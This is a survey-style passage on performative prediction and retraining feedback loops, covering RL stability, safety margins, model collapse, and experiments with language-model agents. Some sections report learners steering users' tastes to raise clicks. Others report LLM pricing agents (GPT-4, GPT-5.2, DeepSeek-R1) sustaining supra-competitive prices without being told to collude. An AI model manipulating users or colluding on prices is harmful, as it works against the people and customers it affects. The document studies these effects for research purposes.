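Reinforcement learning models a system that acts over many steps. The model specifies the system's states, its actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving to each next state. The goal is to maximize total reward, with a reward k steps ahead weighted by ωᵏ, where the discount factor ω is between 0 and 1.

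*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies settings where both the rewards and the transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy. A self-driving car, for example, may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. A policy is stable if, in the environment its deployment creates, no other policy would earn more reward. A policy is optimal if it earns the most reward when each policy is evaluated in the environment its own deployment creates.

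Total reward is a linear function of d(s, a), the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Linear objectives cause the same trouble here as in prediction, so the paper subtracts a penalty and maximizes

Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)²

The penalty strength λ does the work of strong convexity. Let S be the number of states, and let εᵣ and εₚ limit how far rewards and transition probabilities move per unit change in d. Retraining converges to the stable policy of the penalized problem if

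λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2εᵣ + 5S εₚ)/(1 − ω)⁴

The proof for prediction doesn't carry over directly. In prediction, the learner can choose from the same models whatever the data, but here a change in transitions makes some patterns of visits to states impossible and others possible. Mandal and colleagues therefore work with the dual problem, which assigns a number to each state and whose set of permitted solutions never changes.

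The condition is demanding even in a small example. With ten states, two actions, ω = 0.9, transitions that never change, and rewards with εᵣ = 0.001, λ must be above roughly 7,600. The penalty is then at least 19,000 for every policy, while the total reward is at most 10 if single rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the penalized problem is almost entirely about spreading visits evenly. Mandal and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is close to stable for the original problem when feedback is weak, but their error bound grows with 1/(1 − ω)⁶, which is a million in this example.

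Much smaller penalties can be enough in practice. In their simulation, a learner guides an actor across a grid while a second policy, representing the other agents, can override its moves. With λ = 1 and ω = 0.9, retraining settled when the others responded smoothly to the learner's policy and failed when they responded abruptly.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence result to problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features, which allows for many more states. It still uses the penalty.

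### Why mixtures are no longer enough

Randomizing over models removes the need for any limit on feedback when the models only make predictions. Mandal (2026) shows in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that randomizing over policies does not remove this need when transitions depend on the policy deployed.

Suppose a policy earns nothing unless it survives two stages. At each stage one of two actions is safe and the other is fatal, and the safe action is the same at both stages. The environment responds to the deployed policy by making its less-used action safe. The learner deploys policies that split almost evenly between the two actions, half of them leaning slightly towards the first and half towards the second. Each survives about a quarter of the time, and changing the choice at only one stage doesn't improve this. But a policy that always took the first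 action would survive in half of the resulting environments, the ones where that action is safe.

Mandal calls such a mixture locally stable but not globally stable. Local stability compares actions state by state, weighted by how often the deployed policies reach each state, so it misses gains that require several changes at once. Running a version of exponentiated gradient separately in each state always reaches local stability, even if the environment reacts in jumps. Mandal proves that no mixture is globally stable in the survival example when it has two or more stages.

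With a limit on how much transitions can change, approximate global stability is possible. Let ν be the largest total difference between the transition probabilities under any deployed policy and those of a fixed reference environment. Mandal proves that the learner's remaining disadvantage against the best fixed policy falls to at most

ων/(1 − ω)³

At ω = 0.9 and ν = 0.01, this bound is 9. No policy can earn more than 10, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Mandal also proves a lower limit on the error of ων/(8(1 − ω)), or 0.011 here, and concludes that an error proportional to ν is unavoidable. That limit applies only to a learner with few trials, up to about 8,300 here if there are 20 actions. With unlimited data, the survival example still implies some error, but it is proportional to ν², which is much smaller than ν when feedback is weak.

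### Many agents with policies

Local stability extends to many agents without new conditions. If each agent runs the same method on its own rewards, the bound depends on the number of states and the agent's own number of actions, but not on the number of other agents. As with predictions, the agents would have to coordinate their draws from the resulting mixture to use it.

Global stability can fail with two agents even if the environment never reacts. In Mandal's example, the second agent determines which of the first agent's actions is safe, as the environment did above.

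The positive results therefore concern a special class, Markov potential games. In these, a single function of all the policies, the potential, rises by exactly as much as an agent's own total reward when that agent alone changes its policy. Sahitaj and colleagues began the study of independent learners in performative games of this kind in 2025, and their learners reach a stable equilibrium, the multi-agent form of a stable policy. For n agents that follow the gradient of their own reward, Mandal proves a guarantee with a remaining error proportional to

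κ √(Sn) ε_Φ

Here ε_Φ is the most the potential can shift per unit change in the deployed policies, and κ measures how much policies can differ in the states they visit. Doubling the strength of the feedback doubles the error, as does quadrupling the number of agents, n, if ε_Φ stays the same. If each new agent adds its own influence, ε_Φ can grow like √n, as the sensitivities did in the summed forecasting example, and the error then grows in proportion to n. The theorem does not cover agents with opposed interests, like the two in the survival example.

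### Safety margins when other agents react

Robots and self-driving cars often plan around a forecast of where others will be, with a safety margin for forecast errors. Conformal prediction is a way to choose the margin from past errors. For example, an engineer could record the largest error in each of 99 test runs and use the 90th smallest as the margin. The largest error in the next run then has at least a 90 percent chance of staying within the margin, as long as that run comes from the same distribution as the test runs.

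That condition fails if other agents react to the vehicle. The first runs come from a controller without a margin. Adding one changes the vehicle's path, the other agents respond, and their new behaviour produces different forecast errors, which require a different margin. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) treat this as a retraining problem. Their method deploys the controller with the current margin, collects new runs, calculates a new margin, moves the current one most of the way towards it, and repeats until the margin hardly changes.

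The proof multiplies two sensitivities: how far the runs move per unit change in the margin, and how far the margin moves per unit change in the runs. If the product is below 1, the process converges to a single margin that is correct for the behaviour it causes. The second sensitivity may exceed 1, the upper bound that Binny and Dixit argue for under mild assumptions. For example, the largest error might be 0.1 metres in 90.5 percent of runs and 3 metres in the rest. If one percent of all runs switch from the small error to the large one, the earth mover's distance is only 0.029, but the 90 percent margin rises from 0.1 to 3 metres.

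The method was tested in simulated traffic, with 200 runs for the two-agent case. Only one vehicle used a margin in that case, while all three did in the three-agent case. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Agents | Method | Collisions | Success | Errors outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (target 15%) | No margin | 43% | 57% | – |
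| 2 | Calibrated once | 0% | 90.5% | 0.3% |
| 2 | Iterated | 0.5% | 96.5% | 12.4% |
| 2 | Iterated, forecaster retrained | 1.5% | 97% | 4.1% |
| 3 (target 10%) | No margin | 35.2% | 24.5% | – |
| 3 | Calibrated once | 2.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
| 3 | Iterated | 1.0% | 87.5% | 11.0% |
| 3 | Iterated, forecaster retrained | 0% | 97% | 7.1% |

A single calibration made the margin far too wide with two agents, and some vehicles ended up in deadlock. The same calibration made it too narrow with three agents, and errors exceeded it four times as often as intended. A developer would have had trouble knowing in advance whether to widen or narrow it.

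In the three-agent case, iterating without retraining the forecaster gave a success rate no better than a single calibration did, and errors still exceeded the margin slightly more often than the target rate. The stopping rule ended the process after four rounds, but when Binny and Dixit let it continue, the margins began to change again, which they interpret as a sign of an unstable fixed point. A small change between two rounds is therefore weak evidence that a process like this has converged.

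### The incentive to change one's own data

A learner that optimizes return over time can gain by changing the data it will later face. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike drew attention to this incentive in 2020, and a one-state example from Mandal and colleagues illustrates it. A policy chooses action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. Action a gives a reward of ½ − εθ and action b gives ½ + εθ, so choosing action a more often makes action b more valuable.

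When ε = 0.2, a policy that chooses action a 25% of the time gets a reward of 0.45 from a and 0.55 from b, for an average of 0.525. Because b has the higher reward in the data from this policy, retraining switches to b entirely. The rewards then change in response, and the average falls to 0.5. Always choosing b is the only stable policy. The optimal policy keeps choosing a some of the time, despite its lower reward, because doing so raises the reward for b.

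Whether a learner finds such a strategy depends on how its developers compare candidates. Comparing live deployments can reveal the strategy even if the learner has no model of how people react, while refitting on old records can't. One method that Lee and Zrnic analyse splits the population in half, deploys a slightly different model to each half, and moves towards the one with the lower loss. In the coin example from the first section, such a test would favour the overconfident forecast over the calibrated one. Ordinary A/B testing, which also picks the version that does best after release, can reward steering in the same way.

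Some later work makes such gains the explicit goal. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for aiming only at stable policies and seeks an algorithm that reaches the optimal one. If the reward measures clicks, the optimal policy may be the one that changes users in whatever way produces the most clicks.

Choosing a stable policy removes only part of this incentive. A stable policy is optimal when the rules of its environment are held fixed, but those rules can include how a user's tastes respond to recommendations. If tastes are part of the state, shifting them towards items that earn more is ordinary planning, and a stable policy will do it whenever that increases total reward.

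How much a learner can gain also depends on its influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss performative power, a measure of how far a platform can steer participants through its predictions. When many learners compete, each may have too little power over a shared price or road to gain from steering. A personal recommender can still have a lot of influence over its own user, even if it has many competitors.

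### Training against a fixed world

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that standard AI development ignores these reactions. Developers train on fixed data and test on fixed benchmarks, but people, institutions and other AI systems adapt once a system is in use. They call the resulting difference in performance the train-test-deploy gap. They also argue that optimizing against a fixed world undermines itself, because the harder a system exploits past patterns, the faster others adapt and make those patterns obsolete. In the paper's opening scenario, competing booking systems make phantom restaurant reservations, restaurants respond by overbooking, and diners see empty tables in restaurants that are officially full.

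The results above support the first claim. Vehicles calibrated once, on runs recorded before they used a margin, missed their error targets by a lot in both directions. The second claim holds only for some kinds of feedback. In the coin example, the loss of the first informative forecast falls from 0.21 on the old records to 0.194 once the forecast is in use. Self-fulfilling feedback can make a system look better after deployment than it did in testing, even if the people it affects are worse off.

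Trivedi and colleagues cite pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating with each other. The algorithms didn't undermine their own performance, because their owners wanted higher prices. But those prices harmed customers, and a gap defined by the system's own performance wouldn't include that harm.

The paper is also pessimistic about closing the gap with methods that treat other agents as part of the environment. Yet joint retraining is such a method, and it provably converges when feedback is weak enough. The vehicles that retrained their forecasters met their error targets without modeling the other agents' goals. But retraining offers no way to choose between several stable outcomes, such as the bank's two self-confirming scores, and in those cases Trivedi and colleagues' concern about which equilibrium a society ends up in fully applies.

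## Simulations and retraining experiments

The convergence theorems guarantee that retraining settles when feedback is weak enough, but they don't establish what happens when feedback exceeds their limits. Researchers can test this by simulating a distribution map, strengthening the feedback, and checking whether the models still settle. The results can show how much stricter a theorem's limit is than a given problem requires. Because the researchers choose how strongly the simulated borrowers or passengers react, the simulation can't show how strongly real ones do.

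### Applicants who change their features

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theorem on a public credit data set from Kaggle. They used the records of 18,357 people, 45 percent of whom had defaulted. A simulated bank predicts default from ten features with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Applicants can change three of the ten: the share of their available credit they use, the number of credit lines they have open, and the number of real estate loans they hold.

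Each applicant wants a low score θ·x but pays a cost of |x′ − x|²/(2ε) for moving from features x to x′. The best compromise for the three changeable features is

x′ = x − εθ

The constant ε therefore measures how easily applicants can change their features and is also the sensitivity of the distribution map. These changes do not affect whether an applicant repays.

The bank's loss includes a penalty that sets γ to 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β is at least 2. The theorem guarantees convergence only when ε is below γ/β, which is at most 0.027 here. Perdomo and colleagues tried ε values of 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000, and only 0.01 meets this condition. Refitting converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large.

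A version with only two features, both changeable, gives a better idea of where retraining fails. At ε = 25, retraining settled close to the optimal model, and at ε = 100 it oscillated. If this version used the same penalty, ε = 25 is more than 900 times the theorem's limit.

The limit is exact for the worst problem the assumptions allow, but the bank's problem is much easier. All applicants shift their features by the same vector, so the bank's ranking of them doesn't change, and the bank could cancel the shift by adding a constant to every score. If the model had an unpenalized intercept, every refit would give the features the same weights, and retraining would settle within two rounds for any ε. The loss that Perdomo and colleagues report has no such intercept. Some of the instability at high ε therefore comes from the form of the bank's model, not only from the strength of the applicants'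 response.

They also replaced the full refits with single gradient steps. None of the four values of ε was within the limit they had proved for that method, yet the models still converged when ε was small.

### Neural networks on the same data

Mofakhami and colleagues tested their theorem about predictions on the Kaggle data, using the lender from their example, who rejects each applicant with probability equal to the predicted risk plus δ. In the simulation, a rejected applicant keeps fixed features such as income and copies the changeable ones from another person picked at random. The predictor is a neural network with six hidden units.

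A larger δ means weaker feedback here, and the guarantee for neural networks requires δ above ⅔. Mofakhami and colleagues ran the simulation with δ at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The factor that must be below 1 for the guarantee to hold is 18, 3, 0.86 and 0.22 at these values. Retraining settled at 0.7 and 0.9, as the theorem predicts. It also settled with 8, 16 or 32 hidden units. They report that convergence is harder when feedback is stronger, but they tested only four widely spaced values of δ, so we can't tell how far below ⅔ retraining would still work.

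Over many rounds, each applicant's outcome and fixed features stay the same in the training data, while the changeable features vary. The experiments also suggest that the network therefore comes to rely more on the features that applicants can't easily alter.

### Does older data help?

Khorsandi and colleagues repeated this experiment with δ = 0.55 and let the learner train on a mix of data from several rounds. They compared windows covering one round, two rounds, four rounds, the latest half of all rounds, and all rounds. They averaged the results over 500 runs of up to 50 rounds each. Their main measure was the loss shift, the change in a model's loss when its own deployment changes the data.

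Extending the window from one round of data to two nearly halved the loss shift, with most of the reduction in the early rounds. Longer windows reduced it further but by less each time, and using half the history gave almost the same curve as using all of it. Time and memory per round grow in proportion to the window, so the longest windows would use more of both for little benefit.

A small loss shift can mean that a learner is close to the stable model or that it is moving slowly. For example, the self-fulfilling forecasters who averaged all past outcomes had a tiny loss shift while still far from their equilibrium. Performative risk is more informative here. Khorsandi and colleagues found that performative risk oscillated less with longer windows and ended at about the same level for all windows, but the longer windows sometimes had higher risk along the way.

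The experiment also gives little evidence about the wider range of problems for which they proved that two rounds of data are enough. At δ = 0.55, the basic factor, (1 − δ)/δ, is 0.82. Ordinary retraining would already converge at that value if the predictors formed a convex set, so the experiment mainly tests speed.

One experiment tested a lower bound for learners that use past data separately, on an artificial problem built to be hard. With a feedback ratio of 0.498, the bound is a factor of about 0.249 per round in the long run, and none of the windows tested did better.

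### Two ride-share platforms

The best-known simulation with several learners is a pricing game that Narang and colleagues built from public records of Uber and Lyft rides in Boston. Each platform sets prices in eleven locations as differences from a nominal fare, which is $10 in the reported results. Demand for a platform's rides falls when it raises its own price and rises when its rival raises prices.

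The base demand comes from the records, but the response to prices comes from a rule of thumb that a 50 percent price increase cuts demand by 75 percent. For a $10 fare, each extra dollar therefore reduces a platform's demand by 15 percent of its base level.

Each platform minimizes

−½ z·x + (λ/2)|x|²

where x is its list of price differences, z is its demand in each location, and λ, the strength of a penalty on large price differences, is 1. Because the loss is negative revenue plus this penalty, the lowest possible total cost is a negative number. A ratio below 1 between the total cost at an equilibrium and this optimum therefore means that the platforms earn less than they could. The ratio was 0.899 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.829 at the stable equilibrium, so the platforms lost about 10 and 17 percent of the best joint result.

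Narang and colleagues call this best result the social optimum, although it counts only the two platforms and not their passengers. In a symmetric version of the model, prices at the two equilibria fall on opposite sides of the optimum, provided that a platform's own price affects its demand more than its rival's price does. At the stable equilibrium, both platforms take demand as given and charge more than would be best for them jointly. At the Nash equilibrium, each allows for the riders it loses by raising its price but ignores the benefit to its rival, so both charge less than would be best for them jointly. Passengers would presumably share the platforms' preference for the Nash equilibrium over the stable one, but their reason would be its lower prices.

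The figure of 0.829 also depends on the penalty. A platform that takes demand as given sees no reason not to raise its price further, and only the penalty stops it. Consider a single platform in one location with demand 10 − x:

| Penalty λ | Best price difference | Stable price difference | Demand at the stable price | Ratio to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 0.89 |
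| 0.1 | 4.55 | 8.33 | 1.67 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 4.95 | 9.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

With a weak penalty, the stable platform prices itself out of the market. The moderate loss in the Boston simulation is therefore partly a result of the penalty, and it doesn't show that retraining generally costs competing firms about 17 percent. The revenue term also counts only income from the price difference x, not the nominal fare, so the percentages don't refer to total revenue.

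### When one platform ignores the feedback

Narang and colleagues then let platforms ignore some or all of the feedback. A completely myopic platform sets its prices as if demand stayed at its base level. A partially myopic platform accounts for the effect of its own prices on demand, but not the effect of its rival's prices.

When one platform was completely myopic, the other earned more than it would have at the Nash equilibrium. In the model, this is probably because the myopic platform overestimates its demand and charges too much, which drives passengers to its rival. A platform that understands the feedback can therefore profit from a competitor that does not, which gives it little incentive to point out the competitor's mistake.

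In contrast, when at least one platform was partially myopic, both earned less than they would have at the Nash equilibrium. A platform that ignores its rival's price increases underestimates its own demand and charges too little, which also takes passengers from the rival. When both platforms took full account of the feedback, prices rose and demand fell in most locations, and both earned more revenue.

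These results follow from a linear demand curve, which is hard to defend for large price changes. Each dollar added to the fare lowers demand by 15 percent of its base level, so demand reaches zero at $6.67 above the nominal fare and is negative beyond that. Zhong and colleagues use a logistic curve for a similar market, in which demand approaches zero but never reaches it. With the same slope at the nominal fare, a logistic curve leaves 9 percent of base demand after a $10 increase, while the linear formula gives minus 50 percent. Ride records from a period with little price variation would fit both curves about equally well.

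The simulation is more informative about algorithms. Across twenty random starting points, learners that had to estimate their own effect on the data needed almost the same number of rounds as learners that knew it, although the theory allows for a large gap when there are 22 prices to set. The method that observes only its own losses was slower, as expected.

Khorsandi and colleagues later used the same market to test training on older data, but they let prices in one location affect demand in others, drew 25 demand samples per round, and averaged over 200 runs. Training on more rounds made the first few rounds worse, because the early prices were random, but mostly reduced the loss shift after that. Their penalty was also about 35 times as strong relative to revenue as in the earlier study, which makes full refits much less sensitive to demand. The strength of the feedback therefore differs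 greatly between the two studies, even though they share a data set.

### Models that learn from model output

A model can also change its future training data by generating some of it. People post generated text and images on the web, developers collect them, and the next model learns from them. The web is then the shared environment, and its response is partly known because researchers can measure a model's output directly.

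Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied how bias changes when a model is trained partly on its own outputs. Each round adds m human-labeled examples and k examples labeled by the current model to the training set. They found that bias grows little if the model's outputs behave like random draws from its training data, a property they call consistent calibration.

Suppose people label 70 percent of a set of ambiguous photographs as showing women. A model that labels such photographs at random in the same proportion leaves that share unchanged on average. A model that always picks the more likely label labels them all as showing women. If each round of retraining adds equal numbers of human-labelled and model-labelled photographs, the second model pushes the share in the training data towards 85 percent. Models usually choose labels the second way because it is more accurate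 on each photograph, but it amplifies the bias.

More generally, let the model's outputs be b percentage points more biased than its training data. If the human labels have bias h, the bias q of the training data settles where

q = (m·h + k(q + b))/(m + k)

The solution is q = h + (k/m)b, so the model's own bias ends up at h + (1 + k/m)b. If b is 2 points, the model's bias is 4 points above the human level when half of the new data come from people, and 20 points above it when only a tenth do. Taori and Hashimoto tested image classification, labelling roles in pictured scenes, and text generation. In all three, models that behaved more like random draws were more stable.

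### Model collapse

Random errors can build up even if a model has no bias. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models got worse with each generation, but the decline was much smaller when they kept a random tenth of the original data in every round.

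The simplest example of this process is a model that consists of one number, the average of N training cases. The first model is trained on data from people, and its expected squared error is σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of a single case. If each later model is trained only on N cases generated by the previous one, it retains that model's error and adds a new one of the same expected size. After t generations, the expected squared error is tσ²/N.

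In performative prediction terms, this learner has a feedback ratio of exactly 1. Every model is the best fit to the data it generates, so every model is stable and nothing corrects an error. Fresh human data lower the ratio. If people supply a tenth of each round's cases, the ratio is 0.9. By the formula of Zhang and colleagues for retraining on samples, the variance then levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9²), or 5.3, times that of the first model.

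Rare cases are especially likely to disappear. Something that makes up one in a thousand cases has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand. If it is absent, a model that reproduces the frequencies in its data will never generate it again, and neither will any of its successors. Average performance may hardly change at first, so a developer who tracks only average performance could miss the loss.

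### Keeping the old data

The 2024 experiments mostly replaced each data set with the next, but on the web, old pages largely remain when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) study this kind of accumulation in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* For linear regression, they prove that error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old, but stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times a fixed level if all data accumulate.

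The model that learns an average shows where this number comes from. In generation t, the training set contains t batches, and only the newest one brings a new error. This error has a weight of 1/t in the average, so it adds only 1/t² to the variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's:

| Generation | Only the newest data | A tenth fresh human data | All data kept |
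|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.6 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.3 | 1.63 |

In the last column, people wrote only the first batch, which is 1 percent of the training data by generation 100. The error stays small because the training set grows with each generation. A developer who can't train on all of it could draw N cases at random from the growing collection. The error would then level off at roughly three times that of the first model.

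Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments with language models, image models and models that generate molecular shapes. Replacing the data made the models worse over time, and accumulating the data prevented this.

Accumulation is less effective against bias than against random errors, which partly cancel, because bias adds up in the same direction. If each model adds b points of bias and all new data come from models, the bias of the accumulated training set rises by b/t in generation t. The total grows slowly but without limit, reaching about 4.2b after 100 generations and 6.5b after 1,000. Keeping it bounded requires new human data in every round, as in Taori and Hashimoto's setting.

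Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) conclude that even 1 percent of synthetic data can cause it, meaning that a larger training set eventually stops improving the model. In the example of the average, if 1 percent of the cases are off by 10 units, the average is off by 0.1 however many cases there are. This is compatible with the finding that accumulated error stays bounded, since a bounded error need not reach zero. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) count eight definitions of collapse and argue that the most alarming forecasts depend on unrealistic conditions, such as discarding all earlier data.

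### Several models and one web

Most of these experiments follow a single line of models, each learning from its predecessors. But developers who collect text from the web also pick up text generated by competitors' models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) studied this case in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' generated outputs?* They found that models can benefit by picking up concepts missing from their own data, but that their performance on shared tasks can become more alike.

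A simple calculation produces both effects. Suppose two models each learn an average, and their developers' private data have averages of 0 and 10. If each model trained only on its own private data and its own output, the models would stay at 0 and 10. If each instead takes a tenth of its data from its private source and the rest from a web to which both models contribute equally, they settle at 4.5 and 5.5. This improves both models if the true value is 5 and each private source covers only part of the world, but it makes both wrong about their own regions if the sources describe two regions that really differ.

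As in the forecasting examples, the effect of adding more models depends on whether their influence adds up. If n models divide a fixed volume of generated text among themselves, the share of human text stays the same, and so does the limit on bias. If each new model adds k examples of its own while people still add m, the bias of every model settles at

h + (1 + nk/m)b

When k equals m, one model ends up 2b above the human level and ten models end up 11b above it. This assumes all the models are biased in the same direction. Opposite biases would partly cancel, but models from different developers often learn from much the same data, so their biases may well be similar.

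Each developer could measure b by comparing its model's outputs with its training data. The ratio nk/m is harder to measure because it depends on how much text everyone else's models produce and how much of it remains after filtering. In the experiments, the researchers set this ratio themselves.

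## Controlled experiments with AI agents that share an environment

In the simulations of the last section, researchers specified both how the population reacts to a model and how the learner retrains. In experiments with language-model agents, researchers still choose the formula for the environment, but they do not specify how an agent responds to what it sees. The agents in the experiments below have fixed weights and adapt only because each new prompt contains recent results and, in some cases, their own earlier notes. They may therefore respond differently from a retrained model, so a theorem that assumes retraining can fail to predict the outcome even if it describes the environment exactly.

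### Forecasting a price that the forecasts determine

The closest match to performative prediction is an asset market in *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), which repeats a 2008 experiment with people. In each of 50 periods, six agents forecast the next period's price, and their forecasts set the current one:

price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 comes from an interest rate of 5 percent. Agents earn less as their squared error grows, so they have the same loss as the forecasters in earlier sections. The formula is the distribution map. Because it uses the average forecast, each agent's influence shrinks as others join, while the collective influence L stays at 1/1.05, or about 0.95. The only constant forecast that comes true is 60, which is also the asset's fundamental value (the present value of its expected dividends).

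Since L is below 1, joint retraining would settle at 60. If each agent forecast the last price it had seen, the distance from 60 would shrink by about 5 percent per period. But agents can also extend a trend. They know prices only up to the previous period and have to forecast the next one, which is two periods after the last price they know. If all six continued the latest change in a straight line, a small rise above 60 would eventually grow by about 80 percent per period, until the forecasts reached a cap of 1,000. The distribution map is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to predict whether a bubble will form.

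Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models. In markets with six copies of one model, some models kept the price near 60 and others produced bubbles, defined as at least three consecutive periods with the price above 300. Markets that mixed models were less predictable, and the same mixture could settle near 60 in one run and produce repeated bubbles in another. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents used models that produce bubbles in single-model markets.

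The most advanced models tended to forecast the fundamental value, but they switched to following the trend when other agents did. A single agent forecasts better by following the trend once the others do, although each agent that switches pushes the price further up. For example, if five agents keep forecasting 300 and the sixth forecasts the fundamental value of 60, the price is about 250 and the sixth earns nothing.

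*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes a similar rise and fall over 20 rounds in a market where agents submit orders instead of forecasts, both with a single model and with several.

### A warning that defeats itself

Feedback in the asset market is self-fulfilling. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested self-defeating feedback with 50 agents that choose between two identical roads each day. A road that n of N agents use takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. This formula is the distribution map. Because it depends on the share of agents using a road, each agent's influence is again diluted, and one agent adds only 1.6 minutes to a road's travel time.

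Every agent in the main experiment ran on GPT-5.4 mini and saw its own road and travel time for the last five days. The researchers varied only the message that all agents received each morning:

| Daily message | Agents choosing the road that was less crowded the day before | Mean travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 69% | 71 min |
| Name of the less crowded road | 54% | 64 min |
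| The same tip, plus a warning that others may follow it | 4% | 95 min |

Without a message, nearly all the agents switched together from the slower road to the other one each day. This resembles the two-day cycle that Chotibut and colleagues proved occurs when routes are identical.

The warning instead led about 96 percent of the agents to keep using the same road day after day. In the run that the researchers examined, most of the reasons the agents gave mentioned other drivers switching to a road or crowding it. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road needed 95 minutes and could have cut this to 26 by switching alone, so this state is not a Nash equilibrium. The agents are not no-regret learners either, because always taking the other road would have saved most of them over an hour a day. The pattern persisted in all ten populations when the researchers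 extended the runs to 100 days.

Ezaki and colleagues also simulated drivers with a standard learning rule, who favour the road with the lower estimated travel time. Publishing both roads' travel times made these drivers swing between the roads more, but made the language-model agents swing less. The rule cannot represent a sentence, so it treats the tip and the tip with a warning as the same message. A framework that describes drivers only by the travel times they have seen could not have predicted the jump from 64 to 95 minutes.

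The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither froze. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, its average under the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But GPT-6 Luna, the newest model in the study, froze in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, even the five with only the tip. Every prompt included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

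### Sellers that avoid price wars

Sellers' prices affect demand, and therefore the sales data they later see. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents each set a price in each of 300 periods. The distribution map is a demand formula that turns both prices into sales and is hidden from the agents. Each agent receives up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans it wrote in the previous period. If each agent maximized only its own profit in the current period, both would charge $1.47, the Nash equilibrium price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge $1.92.

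Economists showed in 2020 that Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method, can learn to keep prices above the Nash level after long training. GPT-4 did so within 300 periods, without any instruction to collude. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and the average price over the last 50 periods was $1.79. GPT-4 agents charged less when the prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and more after the researchers replaced the agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war.

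Such prices are not an equilibrium in a single period, because if both sellers charge $1.80, one that cuts its price to about $1.61 earns 11 percent more in that period. A seller can still do better by not undercutting if its rival would retaliate later. In the theory of repeated games, almost any price between $1.47 and $1.92 can be an equilibrium when sellers are patient, so the theory doesn't predict which one they will reach.

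Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used a repeated-game model to predict what would weaken collusive pricing, then tested the predictions on agents running a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents charged 22 percent more than the Nash price. As the model predicted, prices were lower when one agent considered only current profit (10 percent above Nash) or couldn't see its rival's past prices (7 percent above). However, the model was right only about the direction of the change, because it rules out any lasting price above Nash when one agent considers only current profit.

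Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers. They compared every group with $1.47, the Nash price for two sellers, but the Nash price falls as sellers join. The last two columns correct for this, using their demand formula:

| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller Nash price | Nash price for this number of sellers | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
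| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged what a monopolist that owned all three would have charged. Groups of five never settled on a common price within 1,000 periods, and the $1.51 figure is the average of the lowest final prices. Adding a fourth and a fifth seller weakens the effect, as Keppo and colleagues conclude, but their percentages greatly overstate how much. In this market too, each seller has less influence as more join, because each new seller takes sales from the others.

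In a smaller check with GPT-5 mini, neither patient nor short-sighted agents set prices as profit-maximizing sellers would. Two patient agents settled at $2.31, well above the monopoly price. By the demand formula, they earned only about 7 percent more than they would have at the Nash price, though customers paid much more. Two short-sighted agents charged $1.05, just above cost, and earned about a tenth of what they would have at the Nash price.

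The information available to agents matters as much as the market they are in. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, and found that most standard learning algorithms eventually charged close to cost. The usual no-regret condition, which the stability theorem requires, does not guarantee this result. Under a stricter condition, called no swap regret, a learner could not have gained by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged the first. Two learners that meet this condition end up with almost no profit.

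Language-model agents kept prices high even in this market if they saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, and set a new price every period. Customers kept 15 percent of the available surplus under those conditions, compared with 95 percent when agents saw only a summary of their own results and chose probabilities for a range of prices every 25 or 50 periods. In a market with milder competition, hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price increase, as did summarizing the history. The sensitivity and the feedback ratio depend on demand and on the loss, which were the same in all these versions, so neither measure could have predicted the difference.

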